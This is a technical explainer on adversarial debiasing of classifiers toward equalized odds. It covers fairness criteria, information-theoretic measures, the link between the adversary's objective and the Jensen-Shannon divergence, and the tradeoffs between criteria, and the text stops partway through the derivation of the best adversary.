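# Adversarial debiasing of classifiers toward equalized odds: the min-max objective and its reduction to a Jensen-Shannon divergence

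## Classifiers, equalized odds and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier so that its output reveals as little as possible about a protected attribute such as sex or race. A predictor learns the main task, such as estimating whether a loan applicant will repay, while an adversary learns to infer the applicant's group from the predictor's output. Training adjusts the predictor to keep its estimates accurate while making the adversary's inference fail. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) described a version aimed at equalized odds, a fairness criterion that requires a classifier to have the same error rates in every group.

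The method's theory rests on the identity that an optimal adversary's average loss equals a constant minus a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart a set of probability distributions are. The part of that divergence that the predictor can change is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. Understanding the identity requires some terms from fair classification and information theory.

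### Scores, losses and stand-in features

A classifier predicts an unknown label Y from observed features X. In the loan example, Y is 1 for an applicant who repays and 0 for one who defaults. Most classifiers produce a score Ŷ between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that Y = 1, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. A threshold of one half makes the fewest mistakes if the scores are accurate. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that a decision maker who loses more from a wrong yes than from a wrong no should set a higher threshold. Two rates summarise the decisions. The true positive rate is the share of people with Y = 1 who get a yes, and the false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 who get a yes.

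Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one person is

loss = −Y log Ŷ − (1 − Y) log(1 − Ŷ).

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 if the applicant repays and 2.303 if the applicant defaults, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. If 70% of the applicants with a certain set of features repay, a score of 0.7 gives those applicants the lowest average loss.

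The protected attribute Z records group membership. Deleting Z from the features generally fails to keep it out of the decisions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, explain this by "redundant encodings", other features from which a model can predict the attribute. ZIP codes are the usual example, since in many places they correlate with race. Several weak signals can also combine to reveal the attribute. *Classification* cites visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A browsing history contains many such signals, and together they can identify gender fairly accurately. If Z helped the original model, a model retrained without it will tend to use the same information from the remaining features and compute nearly the same function. Fairness criteria therefore constrain the model's output.

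### Three fairness criteria

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and a weaker version, equal opportunity, as alternatives to the older criterion of demographic parity. All three criteria concern statistical independence. Two quantities are independent if knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other.

| Criterion | As independence | As rates, for yes-or-no decisions |
|---|---|---|
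| Demographic parity | Ŷ and Z are independent | Every group has the same share of yes decisions |
| Equalized odds | Ŷ and Z are independent given Y | Every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate |
| Equal opportunity | Ŷ and Z are independent given Y = 1 | Every group has the same true positive rate |

Equal opportunity normally applies to the favourable label, here repayment. Some authors call demographic parity "independence" or "statistical parity" and equalized odds "separation".

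An invented lender with 100 applicants in each of two groups shows how the criteria come apart.

| | Repaid, approved | Repaid, refused | Defaulted, approved | Defaulted, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 48 | 12 | 8 | 32 |
| Group 1 | 16 | 4 | 40 | 40 |

The lender approves 56 people in each group, so demographic parity holds. It approves 48 of the 60 repayers in group 0 and 16 of the 20 in group 1, which is 80% both times, so equal opportunity holds too. Equalized odds fails because the lender approves 8 of the 40 defaulters in group 0, or 20%, but 40 of the 80 in group 1, or 50%. Most of the applicants it approves in group 1 go on to default. Hardt and colleagues stress that a decision maker can satisfy demographic parity while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

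To reach equalized odds the lender could refuse 24 more of the defaulters in group 1, leaving 16 approvals among 80. Both false positive rates are then 20%. But the lender now approves only 32 people in group 1 against 56 in group 0, and demographic parity is gone. The reason lies in the base rates, meaning the share of each group whose true label is positive, which are 60% and 20%. Under equalized odds a group's approval rate is

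false positive rate + base rate × (true positive rate − false positive rate),

and the two error rates in this formula are common to all groups. Approval rates can then match only if the base rates match or if the classifier approves repayers and defaulters equally often, which would make it useless. A problem set from a University course, CS 442: Trustworthy Machine Learning's *Homework 2* (2023), states the same result as an incompatibility theorem for yes-or-no labels and two groups.

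A perfect classifier, with Ŷ = Y for everyone, satisfies equalized odds, but so does one that approves everyone. The criterion therefore has to be combined with an accuracy objective. Critics dispute whether equal error rates are the right requirement, partly because the recorded labels may reflect past injustice.

The definitions also apply to scores. If a score is independent of Z given Y, then every decision rule that applies one threshold to all groups satisfies equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues note. Equalized odds at one threshold does not guarantee this independence, because the groups' error rates can be equal at a threshold of 0.5 and unequal at 0.6. Equalized odds is therefore a stronger condition for a score than for one set of decisions.

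### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable Z that takes the value z with probability p(z),

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A fair coin has entropy log 2, about 0.693 nats, which is the maximum for any two-outcome variable. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and a coin that always lands heads has zero entropy.

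The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. In the loan table the two groups are equally large, so H(Z) is 0.693 nats. Three quarters of the 80 repayers belong to group 0, which gives an entropy of 0.562. One third of the 120 defaulters do, which gives 0.637. Weighting these entropies by the shares of repayers and defaulters, 0.4 and 0.6, gives H(Z|Y) = 0.607. The true label alone therefore carries 0.693 − 0.607 = 0.086 nats of information about the group.

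The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. If outcomes follow P and a model forecasts Q, the model's expected cross-entropy is H(P) + KL(P‖Q). The first term does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero when Q equals P, so the lowest expected loss any model can reach is the entropy H(P). This holds for both the predictor and the adversary, and the formula for the best adversary follows from it.

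KL divergence is not symmetric. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Then KL(P‖Q) is 0.511 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.368. KL(P‖Q) can also be infinite. This happens if Q never lands tails but P sometimes does, because log [p(x)/q(x)] then has no finite value for tails.

Mutual information measures how much two variables have to do with each other. It is the drop in uncertainty about one from learning the other,

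I(Z;Ŷ) = H(Z) − H(Z|Ŷ),

and it also equals the KL divergence of the joint distribution of Z and Ŷ from the distribution they would have if they were independent with the same individual frequencies. It is zero exactly when they are independent, so demographic parity is the condition I(Z;Ŷ) = 0. The conditional form applies the same idea within each value of Y and averages the results:

I(Z;Ŷ|Y) = H(Z|Y) − H(Z|Ŷ,Y).

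The conditional mutual information I(Z;Ŷ|Y) is zero exactly when Ŷ and Z are independent given Y, which is equalized odds. For the lender's original decisions, I(Z;Ŷ) is zero because the approval rates match, but I(Z;Ŷ|Y) is about 0.026 nats. The decision alone therefore gives no information about an applicant's group, but it does for an applicant known to have defaulted, since five out of six approved defaulters belong to group 1.

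### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both awkward features of KL divergence by comparing each distribution with their mixture. For two distributions with equal weights, let M = ½P + ½Q. Then

JSD(P,Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Swapping P and Q does not change the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The divergence is always finite, because M gives some probability to every outcome that P or Q can produce. In the equal-weight case it cannot exceed log 2, which it reaches when P and Q have no outcome in common. Nielsen (2021), in *Jensen-Shannon divergence and diversity index*, traces the name to a 1991 paper by Jianhua Lin and the quantity to Robin Sibson's "information radius" of 1969.

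For the fair coin and the 90% coin, the mixture lands heads 70% of the time. The calculation takes three lines:

KL(P‖M) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) = −0.168 + 0.255 = 0.087

KL(Q‖M) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116

JSD(P,Q) = ½ (0.087 + 0.116) ≈ 0.102 nats

Protected groups are rarely of equal size, and there may be more than two of them, so the fairness application needs a more general version. Take distributions P₁, …, Pₙ with positive weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to 1, and let M = Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ. The divergence is then

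JSD = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖M) = H(M) − Σᵢ wᵢ H(Pᵢ),

where H(M) and H(Pᵢ) are the entropies of a draw from M and from Pᵢ. Martins, Aguiar and Figueiredo (2008), in *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, give both expressions and also identify the quantity as a mutual information, which is the fact that adversarial debiasing depends on.

The proof is short. Pick a label B at random, with probability wᵢ for the value i, and then draw a sample S from Pᵢ. The pair (i, s) has probability wᵢPᵢ(s). Someone who sees only the sample faces the mixture M, so if S and B were independent the pair would have probability wᵢM(s). Mutual information is the KL divergence between these two joint distributions:

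I(S;B) = Σᵢ Σₛ wᵢPᵢ(s) log [wᵢPᵢ(s) / (wᵢM(s))].

The weights inside the logarithm cancel, and what remains is Σᵢ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖M), the JSD.

The JSD is the average information that one sample gives about which distribution it came from. If we choose one of the two coins at random and toss it once, the result has entropy 0.611 nats, because heads comes up 70% of the time overall. Once the coin is known, the average entropy is ½(0.693 + 0.325) = 0.509 nats. The difference is again 0.102 nats, about 15% of the 0.693 nats needed to identify the coin. The identity also implies that, in the general case, the JSD cannot exceed the entropy of the label, since that is the most information a sample can give about it.

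In the fairness setting, the label B is the protected attribute and the sample is the classifier's output. Among the lender's 120 defaulters, the two groups have approval probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 and weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Their overall approval rate is 0.4, so the divergence is 0.673 − (1/3 × 0.500 + 2/3 × 0.693) = 0.044 nats. Among the repayers, both probabilities are 0.8 and the divergence is zero. Averaging over defaulters and repayers, with a weight of 0.6 on defaulters, gives 0.6 × 0.044, or 0.026 nats, which is the value of I(Z;Ŷ|Y) above.

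### Two models in competition

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) popularized training one model against another. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator turns random noise into artificial samples, such as images, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample is real. The objective is the average of log D over real samples plus the average of log(1 − D) over generated ones. Training is a min-max game because it adjusts the discriminator to increase this objective and the generator to decrease it. For a fixed generator and the best possible discriminator, the objective equals −log 4 + 2 JSD(real, generated), where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It reaches its minimum only when the generated samples have the same distribution as the real ones. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues alternate between small updates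 of the two networks, since training the discriminator to completion at every step would take too much computation and cause overfitting.

Credit for the idea of training two networks against each other is contested. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, argues that GANs are an instance of his earlier scheme, in which one network minimises the objective that another maximises. His 1991 method, "predictability minimization", is closer in purpose to debiasing because it uses the competition to remove a statistical dependence, whereas a GAN uses it to imitate data. In this method, an encoder learns to describe data by several components while a second network learns to predict each component from the others, and the encoder is trained to make those predictions less accurate.

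Edwards and Storkey (2015) brought the approach to fairness in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, and they credit that 1991 work. Their adversary learns to predict the protected attribute from a representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from the features on the way to its output. Their target was demographic parity.

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, also attached the adversary to a hidden layer, and asked which examples it should train on. Training it on examples with both labels pushes the representation toward independence from Z, and hence the output toward demographic parity. Training it only on examples with Y = 1 targets equal opportunity instead. Their experiments predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, with gender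 as the protected attribute. An adversary trained only on high earners most narrowed the gender gap in correct predictions for high earners, and one trained only on low earners most narrowed the gap for low earners.

Removing group information from a hidden layer is a stronger condition than the fairness criteria require. If a representation is independent of Z given Y, so is every output computed from it, but an output can satisfy the condition while the hidden layers still encode the group. Beutel and colleagues observe that the stronger condition may reduce accuracy. An adversary that takes only the output as input avoids imposing it. In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) had already built such an adversary for particle physics, where the unwanted variable was a source of measurement uncertainty. They also stated the conditional requirement,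 independence within one or more chosen labels, and proposed enforcing it for a given label by restricting the adversary's data to examples with that label.

Zhang and colleagues put the adversary on the output as well, and for equalized odds they gave it the true label as a second input. One adversary then covers both labels. It can already exploit whatever Y reveals about the group, such as the 0.086 nats in the loan table, so the predictor's output helps it only by what that output adds. For demographic parity the adversary receives the output alone, and for equal opportunity it trains on examples with one label, as in the work of Beutel and colleagues. In every case it reads the score and not the thresholded decision, because gradient-based training needs an output that varies smoothly. (Their printed definition of equalized odds conditions on Ŷ where it should condition on Y, a slip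 that the formula below it corrects.)

A small simulation in the same paper, aimed at demographic parity, shows how such training changes a model. The protected attribute r is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden quantity v equals r plus random noise. The input u is a noisy measurement of v, and the label depends on a separate noisy measurement. Ordinary logistic regression on r and u learned a score that rises with 0.7u + 0.7r. Deleting r would not have removed its influence, because u is correlated with it. When the model was trained against an adversary, its score instead rose with 0.6u − 0.6r. The difference u − r has the same distribution in both groups, so the model had learned to use r to subtract r's effect from u, which it could not have done without r as an input.

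## Deciding whether equalized odds is the right target

A developer who plans to use adversarial debiasing must first decide whether the classifier should satisfy equalized odds. The main arguments for the criterion are that a perfect classifier satisfies it and that it penalises a classifier that works well only for the majority.

A lender that could predict every outcome perfectly would approve everyone who will repay and no one else. Equalized odds allows these decisions, but demographic parity rules them out in the loan example because the two groups have different repayment rates. To equalize approval rates, the lender would have to refuse some repayers in group 0 or approve some defaulters in group 1. Hardt and colleagues argue that a perfect prediction can hardly count as discriminatory, and that equalized odds becomes easier to satisfy as a classifier becomes more accurate.

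Ordinary training minimises an average loss, on which a small group has little effect. Suppose a classifier approves 95% of the repayers in a group that supplies nine tenths of all repayers, and 60% of the repayers in the other group. Its overall true positive rate is still 91.5%. Equalized odds rules out this difference by requiring the same error rates for all groups, so the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict limits what the lender can achieve for anyone. This gives the lender a reason to collect data and features that improve predictions for that group. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker.

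### What equalized odds costs in other kinds of parity

Another criterion, predictive parity, requires Y and Z to be independent given Ŷ. For a lender, this means that approved applicants must be equally likely to repay whatever their group, and the same must hold among refused applicants. I(Z;Y|Ŷ) measures the gap from predictive parity, just as I(Z;Ŷ) measures the gap from demographic parity and I(Z;Ŷ|Y) the gap from equalized odds.

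One identity links all three gaps. The information that Ŷ and Y together give about Z is H(Z) − H(Z|Ŷ,Y). Adding and subtracting H(Z|Ŷ) splits it into

[H(Z) − H(Z|Ŷ)] + [H(Z|Ŷ) − H(Z|Ŷ,Y)] = I(Z;Ŷ) + I(Z;Y|Ŷ).

Adding and subtracting H(Z|Y) instead gives I(Z;Y) + I(Z;Ŷ|Y). Both sums equal the same quantity, so

I(Z;Ŷ) + I(Z;Y|Ŷ) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;Ŷ|Y).

The term I(Z;Y) depends only on the data, and for yes-or-no labels it is zero only if the base rates are equal. Under equalized odds the last term vanishes, which leaves

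I(Z;Ŷ) + I(Z;Y|Ŷ) = I(Z;Y).

If the base rates differ, the right side is positive, so demographic parity and predictive parity cannot both hold. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds can reduce one of these gaps only by increasing the other. The loan example shows the split, in nats:

| | Original decisions | After refusing 24 more defaulters in group 1 | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
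| Demographic parity gap, I(Z;Ŷ) | 0 | 0.0295 | 0.0863 |
| Predictive parity gap, I(Z;Y\|Ŷ) | 0.1128 | 0.0568 | 0 |
| Equalized odds gap, I(Z;Ŷ\|Y) | 0.0265 | 0 | 0 |
| Information in the labels, I(Z;Y) | 0.0863 | 0.0863 | 0.0863 |

After the extra refusals, an approved applicant has an 86% chance of repaying in group 0 and a 50% chance in group 1. Some difference of this kind is unavoidable for an imperfect classifier. With a base rate p, the share of approved applicants who repay is

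p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR],

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If the groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, a classifier that is better than chance gives them the same share only when FPR is zero. The corresponding calculation for refused applicants requires a TPR of one. Only a perfect classifier meets both conditions.

The conflict became public in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether a defendant would commit another crime. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) recounts that the tool's designers had aimed at predictive parity. A later analysis found that the tool wrongly flagged African American defendants as high-risk more often than Caucasian defendants, and wrongly rated Caucasian defendants as low-risk more often.

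Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, explain in more detail where the gaps overlap. They divide the information that Ŷ and Y contain about Z into four nonnegative parts, and each gap is the sum of two of them.

| Information about Z | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
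| Only in the prediction | Yes | Yes | No |
| In both the prediction and the label | Yes | No | No |
| Only in the label | No | No | Yes |
| Only in the two combined | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row covers cases that demographic parity misses. Suppose half the candidates in each of two equally large groups are qualified, and an employer hires the qualified candidates from one group and the unqualified candidates from the other. The hiring rates match, so the decision alone gives no information about the group. But the decision and the candidate's qualification together determine the group, so the equalized odds gap reaches its maximum, 0.693 nats.

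Hamman and Dutta also trained neural networks to predict incomes above $50,000 from the Adult census data, again with gender as the protected attribute. The labels carried 0.037 bits (0.026 nats) of information about gender. A penalty for violating equalized odds reduced that gap to 0.001 bits and left gaps of 0.011 bits in demographic parity and 0.027 bits in predictive parity. Penalising all three gaps at once reduced the first two to zero, to three decimals, but raised the predictive parity gap to 0.037 bits, equal to the labels' information about gender. When base rates differ, a yes-or-no classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if it has no predictive value. The combined penalties therefore seem a poor choice, since they probably removed most of the networks' predictive value.

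Bargh and colleagues derive that last incompatibility by starting instead from equal approval rates. If a classifier must approve a share q of a group, the possible pairs of true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) form a straight line whose slope depends on the group's base rate. The lines for two groups with different base rates cross only where TPR = FPR = q, which is what approving people at random would achieve. In their invented mortgage example, a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay on time. A bank that preselects 70% of the repayers and 30% of the others in both groups preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young workers. To preselect 30% of each group while keeping the TPR at 70%, it needs an FPR of 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young workers.

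The result matters for audits that have no true labels. Bargh and colleagues cite an assessment framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that recommends demographic parity for profiling algorithms and does not explicitly mention error rates. Such an audit can approve a classifier with very unequal error rates, or flag one whose error rates are equal. Bargh and colleagues recommend that auditors at least estimate whether base rates differ before interpreting the audit's result.

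### Biased labels

Equalized odds treats the recorded label as the truth. Suppose two groups each have 100 employees, 50 of whom do good work, but managers give good ratings to all 50 in group 0 and to only 25 of the 50 in group 1. A classifier that reproduces the ratings perfectly satisfies equalized odds, because Ŷ = Y. Measured against the actual quality of the work, its true positive rate is 100% in group 0 and 50% in group 1. The criterion's main attraction is that it allows a classifier to predict Y perfectly, but here that means allowing it to copy the managers' bias.

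In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) explicitly make the necessary assumption that the recorded data are unbiased, and they do not analyze how the data were generated. Bargh and colleagues consider this assumption realistic when the label records whether people repaid a loan, but potentially unrealistic when it records past human decisions, such as hiring.

Defenders of equalized odds can answer that biased labels harm every method that learns from them, including ordinary training for accuracy. Demographic parity avoids the problem only by ignoring the label. Hardt and colleagues therefore tell developers to scrutinise the target variable for each application. This answer works fairly well for measured outcomes such as loan repayment, although a lender usually observes repayment only among the applicants it approved. It works badly when the labels are disputed judgments,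 because equalized odds then measures agreement with those judgments. In that case the developer needs a better label or a criterion that doesn't use one.

### Different causes behind the same data

Equalized odds is an observational criterion, which means it depends only on the joint distribution of the label, the protected attribute, the features and the prediction. Hardt and colleagues themselves showed a limit of all such criteria with two situations that produce the same distribution for different reasons. In both, the protected attribute Z and the label Y take the values −1 and 1 and agree 88% of the time.

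In one situation, a feature X₂ equals the true label Y plus random noise, so it depends on group membership Z only through Y. An insurance applicant's driving record might be such a feature. The most accurate score is X₂ + Z, which adds group membership to the record and looks like profiling. The best score under equalized odds is X₂ alone.

In the other situation, a feature X₃, such as income, differs between the groups and directly determines the chance that Y = 1. The most accurate score is X₃, which many people would consider legitimate. The best score under equalized odds is X₃ − Z, so two applicants with the same income receive different scores if they belong to different groups. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the adversarially trained model performed a similar subtraction.

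Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that Y, Z, the most accurate score and the equalized odds score have the same joint distribution in both situations. Any test that uses only these quantities therefore gives the same result for profiling by group as for the use of income.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, turned this example into a general objection. They ask the developer to draw a graph of which variables influence which, and to mark as "resolving" those through which the protected attribute may acceptably affect a decision. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if the attribute influences it along a path that no resolving variable blocks. In Berkeley's college admissions, for example, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments, and after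 adjustment for department their rate was slightly higher. Whether the overall difference is discriminatory depends on whether the choice of department counts as resolving, which can't be determined from the admission figures. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no observational criterion can generally determine whether the most accurate predictor, or the most accurate predictor under equalized odds, shows unresolved discrimination.

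Data can still reveal unresolved discrimination under further assumptions. These include faithfulness, which means that variables are never independent just because influences happen to cancel. But Kilbertus and colleagues note that predictor design naturally produces such cancellation, and the score X₃ − Z is an example.

Hardt and colleagues give a more practical answer. They present equalized odds as a way to measure possible unfairness and find cases that need investigation, not as proof of fairness. The causal alternative also requires a graph that people may dispute and judgments about which variables are resolving. The objection is still a good reason to write down, before training, why each important feature differs between groups. If the developer considers a difference in income a legitimate basis for a lending decision, enforcing equalized odds may remove influence that the developer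 meant to keep.

### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) judge fairness criteria by their outcomes. Their example is a college with a limited number of places. Its stakeholders all want to admit students who will graduate, but they differ in how much they value admitting more students from an underrepresented group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another feasible policy that every stakeholder prefers. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy under a causal version of equalized odds was strongly Pareto dominated because another policy produced both more graduates and more diversity.

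Their main theorem covers the causal version, which replaces the recorded label with the outcome a person would have if admitted. A corollary extends the result to ordinary equalized odds. For almost every distribution of features and labels, any policy that satisfies the criterion exactly is strongly Pareto dominated, under these assumptions:

- The decision maker can give positive decisions to only a limited share of people.
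- Stakeholders agree on whether a positive decision for a given person is worthwhile and on how to rank people within each group, though they may weigh the groups differently.
- Each group can include people for whom a positive decision is worthwhile.
- The value of a positive decision varies continuously across the population, so no sizeable block of people has exactly the same value.

"Almost every" has a technical meaning here: the exceptions are as rare as a random real number that hits a chosen value exactly.

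Counting equations explains the result. An efficient policy ranks the people in each group by value and admits those above a threshold, so two groups require two thresholds. Requiring equal admission rates among future graduates ties one threshold to the other, and the limit on places then fixes both. Also requiring equal admission rates among future non-graduates adds a third equation, which the two thresholds can satisfy only by coincidence.

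The theorem's conclusion can fail if one of its assumptions does not hold. Nilforoshan and colleagues give a counterexample in which half the applicants are tied in value. A college can adjust a lottery among the tied applicants to meet the causal criterion and remain efficient, even after small changes in the distribution. The theorem also assumes that policies are judged only by the sum of their effects on individuals, so it does not cover a stakeholder who values equal error rates for their own sake. It applies only to exact equality and does not quantify the loss, so a policy with nearly equal error rates could still be efficient.

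These points limit the objection but do not remove it. A decision maker who cares only about outcomes such as graduation and diversity has little reason to impose equalized odds, and Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend optimising those outcomes directly. They acknowledge that this requires estimates of what each decision would cause and agreement on how much to value each outcome.

### When a useful classifier cannot reach the target

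Tang and Zhang ask whether equalized odds is possible at all for a deterministic classifier, one that always gives the same decision for the same inputs. They assume that Z and Y are dependent, that every combination of their values occurs, that Z does not fully determine Y, and that the features carry some information about Y. A deterministic function of Z and X then satisfies equalized odds if and only if two conditions hold:

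- Every possible decision occurs in every group.
- For each decision and each true label, the feature values that lead to that decision have the same total probability in every group.

The second condition is equalized odds written out over the features, and it can be hard to meet. In an invented example, a lender knows only each applicant's group and whether the applicant has a steady income. In group 0, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have a steady income. In group 1, the figures are 70% and 30%. Within each group, a deterministic lender can approve everyone, no one, only those with a steady income, or only those without. The groups have equal error rates only if the lender approves everyone in both groups or no one in either.

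The lender can solve the problem by randomizing some of its decisions. In group 1 it can approve everyone with a steady income. In group 0 it can approve a random five sixths of those with a steady income and a random one sixth of those without. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%. Tang and Zhang prove that for yes-or-no decisions, any classifier with some predictive value can be randomly adjusted to satisfy equalized odds and still have some predictive value.

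This solution lowers accuracy for group 0 without benefiting group 1, and it may give two identical applicants different decisions. Tang and Zhang acknowledge that randomness may be unwelcome when the stakes are high. A continuous feature reduces the need for an explicit lottery, since a deterministic rule could use the last digits of an applicant's income instead. But that would be no easier to justify to a refused applicant.

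The difficulty also affects numerical predictions. Tang and Zhang show that in a class of linear models with mostly non-Gaussian noise, no linear prediction that uses the available feature can satisfy equalized odds. In simulations of such data, a statistical test almost always detected a violation by a deterministic neural network. When they gave the network random noise as an extra input, the test often found no violation if the test set was not much larger than the training set. A developer who wants a deterministic classifier should therefore aim to approximate equalized odds and decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable.

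### The data required and the choice of equal opportunity instead

To train for equalized odds, a developer needs the true label and the protected attribute for each training example. The finished classifier needs the attribute only if it is one of the input features. Each combination of group and label also needs enough people. The loan table has only 20 repayers in group 1, so changing the decision for one of them moves that group's true positive rate by five percentage points.

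Equal opportunity avoids some of the difficulties above. It removes one of the three equations in the Pareto argument, so two thresholds can satisfy both it and the limit on places, although the resulting policy may not be efficient. Hardt and colleagues show that when a score varies continuously, a separate threshold for each group is enough to achieve equal opportunity without randomness.

They compared the costs on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. Their hypothetical lender makes money on borrowers who have at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

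Equalized odds cost the lender more than equal opportunity because the lender had to predict default as poorly for every group as for the hardest one. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of all races. The contrast might be smaller in practice, because Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on a particular new loan.

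The choice between equal opportunity and equalized odds depends largely on who is harmed by the errors that equal opportunity ignores. The lender satisfies equal opportunity with its original decisions, but approves defaulters more often in group 1 than in group 0. If the lender alone bears the losses, that difference may be acceptable, and it gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions for group 1. If default leaves borrowers with debts and a damaged credit record, the lender's mistakes harm group 1 more, and equalized odds is the better target. For a tool like COMPAS, the favourable label is not reoffending, so equal opportunity would already equalise the rate at which people who would not reoffend are wrongly flagged as high-risk. Equalized odds would also equalise the rate at which people who do reoffend are wrongly rated low-risk, which matters if unequal leniency is also a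 concern.

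## Writing the min-max objective and solving for the best adversary

Adversarial debiasing makes equalized odds part of training by using a second model to measure the violation. The predictor and the adversary share one formula, which training minimises over predictors and maximises over adversaries:

min over predictors, max over D: E[ℓ(Ŷ,Y)] − λ E[−log D(Z|Ŷ,Y)].

The first term is the average prediction loss, normally the cross-entropy. In the second term, D(z|ŷ,y) is the probability the adversary assigns to group z for a person with score ŷ and true label y. These probabilities sum to one across the groups. The adversary's loss for a person is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to that person's actual group. The fairness weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much this loss counts.

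The adversary's loss has a minus sign in the objective, so the adversary maximises the objective by guessing groups as well as it can. The predictor can lower the objective by predicting Y better or by making the adversary's guesses worse. When λ = 0, the adversary has no effect and the predictor trains only to predict Y.

Louppe and colleagues wrote an objective of this form for an adversary that receives only the score. In *FR-Train*, a method for training fair classifiers on data that an attacker may have altered, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) gave the adversary the true label as well and solved the objective for any number of groups. They also showed that it is simple to compute, because averaging log D over the training examples weights each combination of group and label by its frequency, so the developer doesn't need to know those frequencies. The adversary is an ordinary classifier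 trained with cross-entropy loss. The developer discards it after training, so the finished predictor never needs the true label.

### What the adversary receives

The loan example shows why the adversary needs Y. The lender originally approved both groups at the same rate, so an adversary that receives only the decision can do no better than a coin toss, and its loss is 0.693 nats. The adversary's loss therefore does not push the predictor to change, even though the groups' false positive rates differ.

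A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, but an adversary without Y can use the groups' different repayment rates to lower its loss from 0.693 to 0.607. Training would then push the predictor away from perfect accuracy. If the adversary also receives Y, the perfect classifier's output gives it no additional information about the group.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, tested adding the label to the adversary's input on two tasks, classifying the sentiment of tweets in two dialects of English and inferring people's occupations from their biographies. They selected the fairest models that lost at most 5% of accuracy on development data. On the tweets, adding the label raised accuracy from 68.1% to 70.3% and a fairness score based on true positive rates from 92.9 to 95.2. On the biographies, accuracy rose from 77.2% to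 77.6% and fairness from 62.0 to 63.7. These gains were smaller than the variation between training runs, so the theoretical argument is the stronger reason to include the label.

The adversary should also be able to use the score differently for each label. A simple logistic adversary that converts a + bŷ + cy into a probability has the same slope, b, on the score ŷ for every label y. If group 1 has higher scores than group 0 among defaulters and lower scores among repayers, no single slope can describe both patterns. The adversary used by Han and colleagues avoids this by combining a transformation shared by all labels with a separate one for each label. A developer can also train one adversary per label.

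The other two fairness criteria need only small changes to the objective.

| Target | Adversary's inputs | Adversary's training examples | Best adversary | Resulting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Ŷ and Y | Everyone | P(z\|ŷ,y) | λ I(Z;Ŷ\|Y) |
| Demographic parity | Ŷ | Everyone | P(z\|ŷ) | λ I(Z;Ŷ) |
| Equal opportunity | Ŷ | People with Y = 1 | P(z\|ŷ,Y=1) | λ I(Z;Ŷ\|Y=1) |

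In all three cases the adversary receives the score. A slight change in the predictor's weights changes every score a little but almost none of the decisions, so an adversary that received decisions would give the predictor a gradient of zero.

The disadvantage of using the score is that it penalizes differences that may never affect a decision. If a lender approves everyone with a score above 0.5, it doesn't matter in practice if one group's approved applicants cluster at 0.6 and the other's at 0.9, but the adversary can use that pattern to tell the groups apart.

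### Solving for the best adversary

To find the best adversary, hold the predictor fixed. The prediction loss is then a constant, and the adversary's task is to maximise

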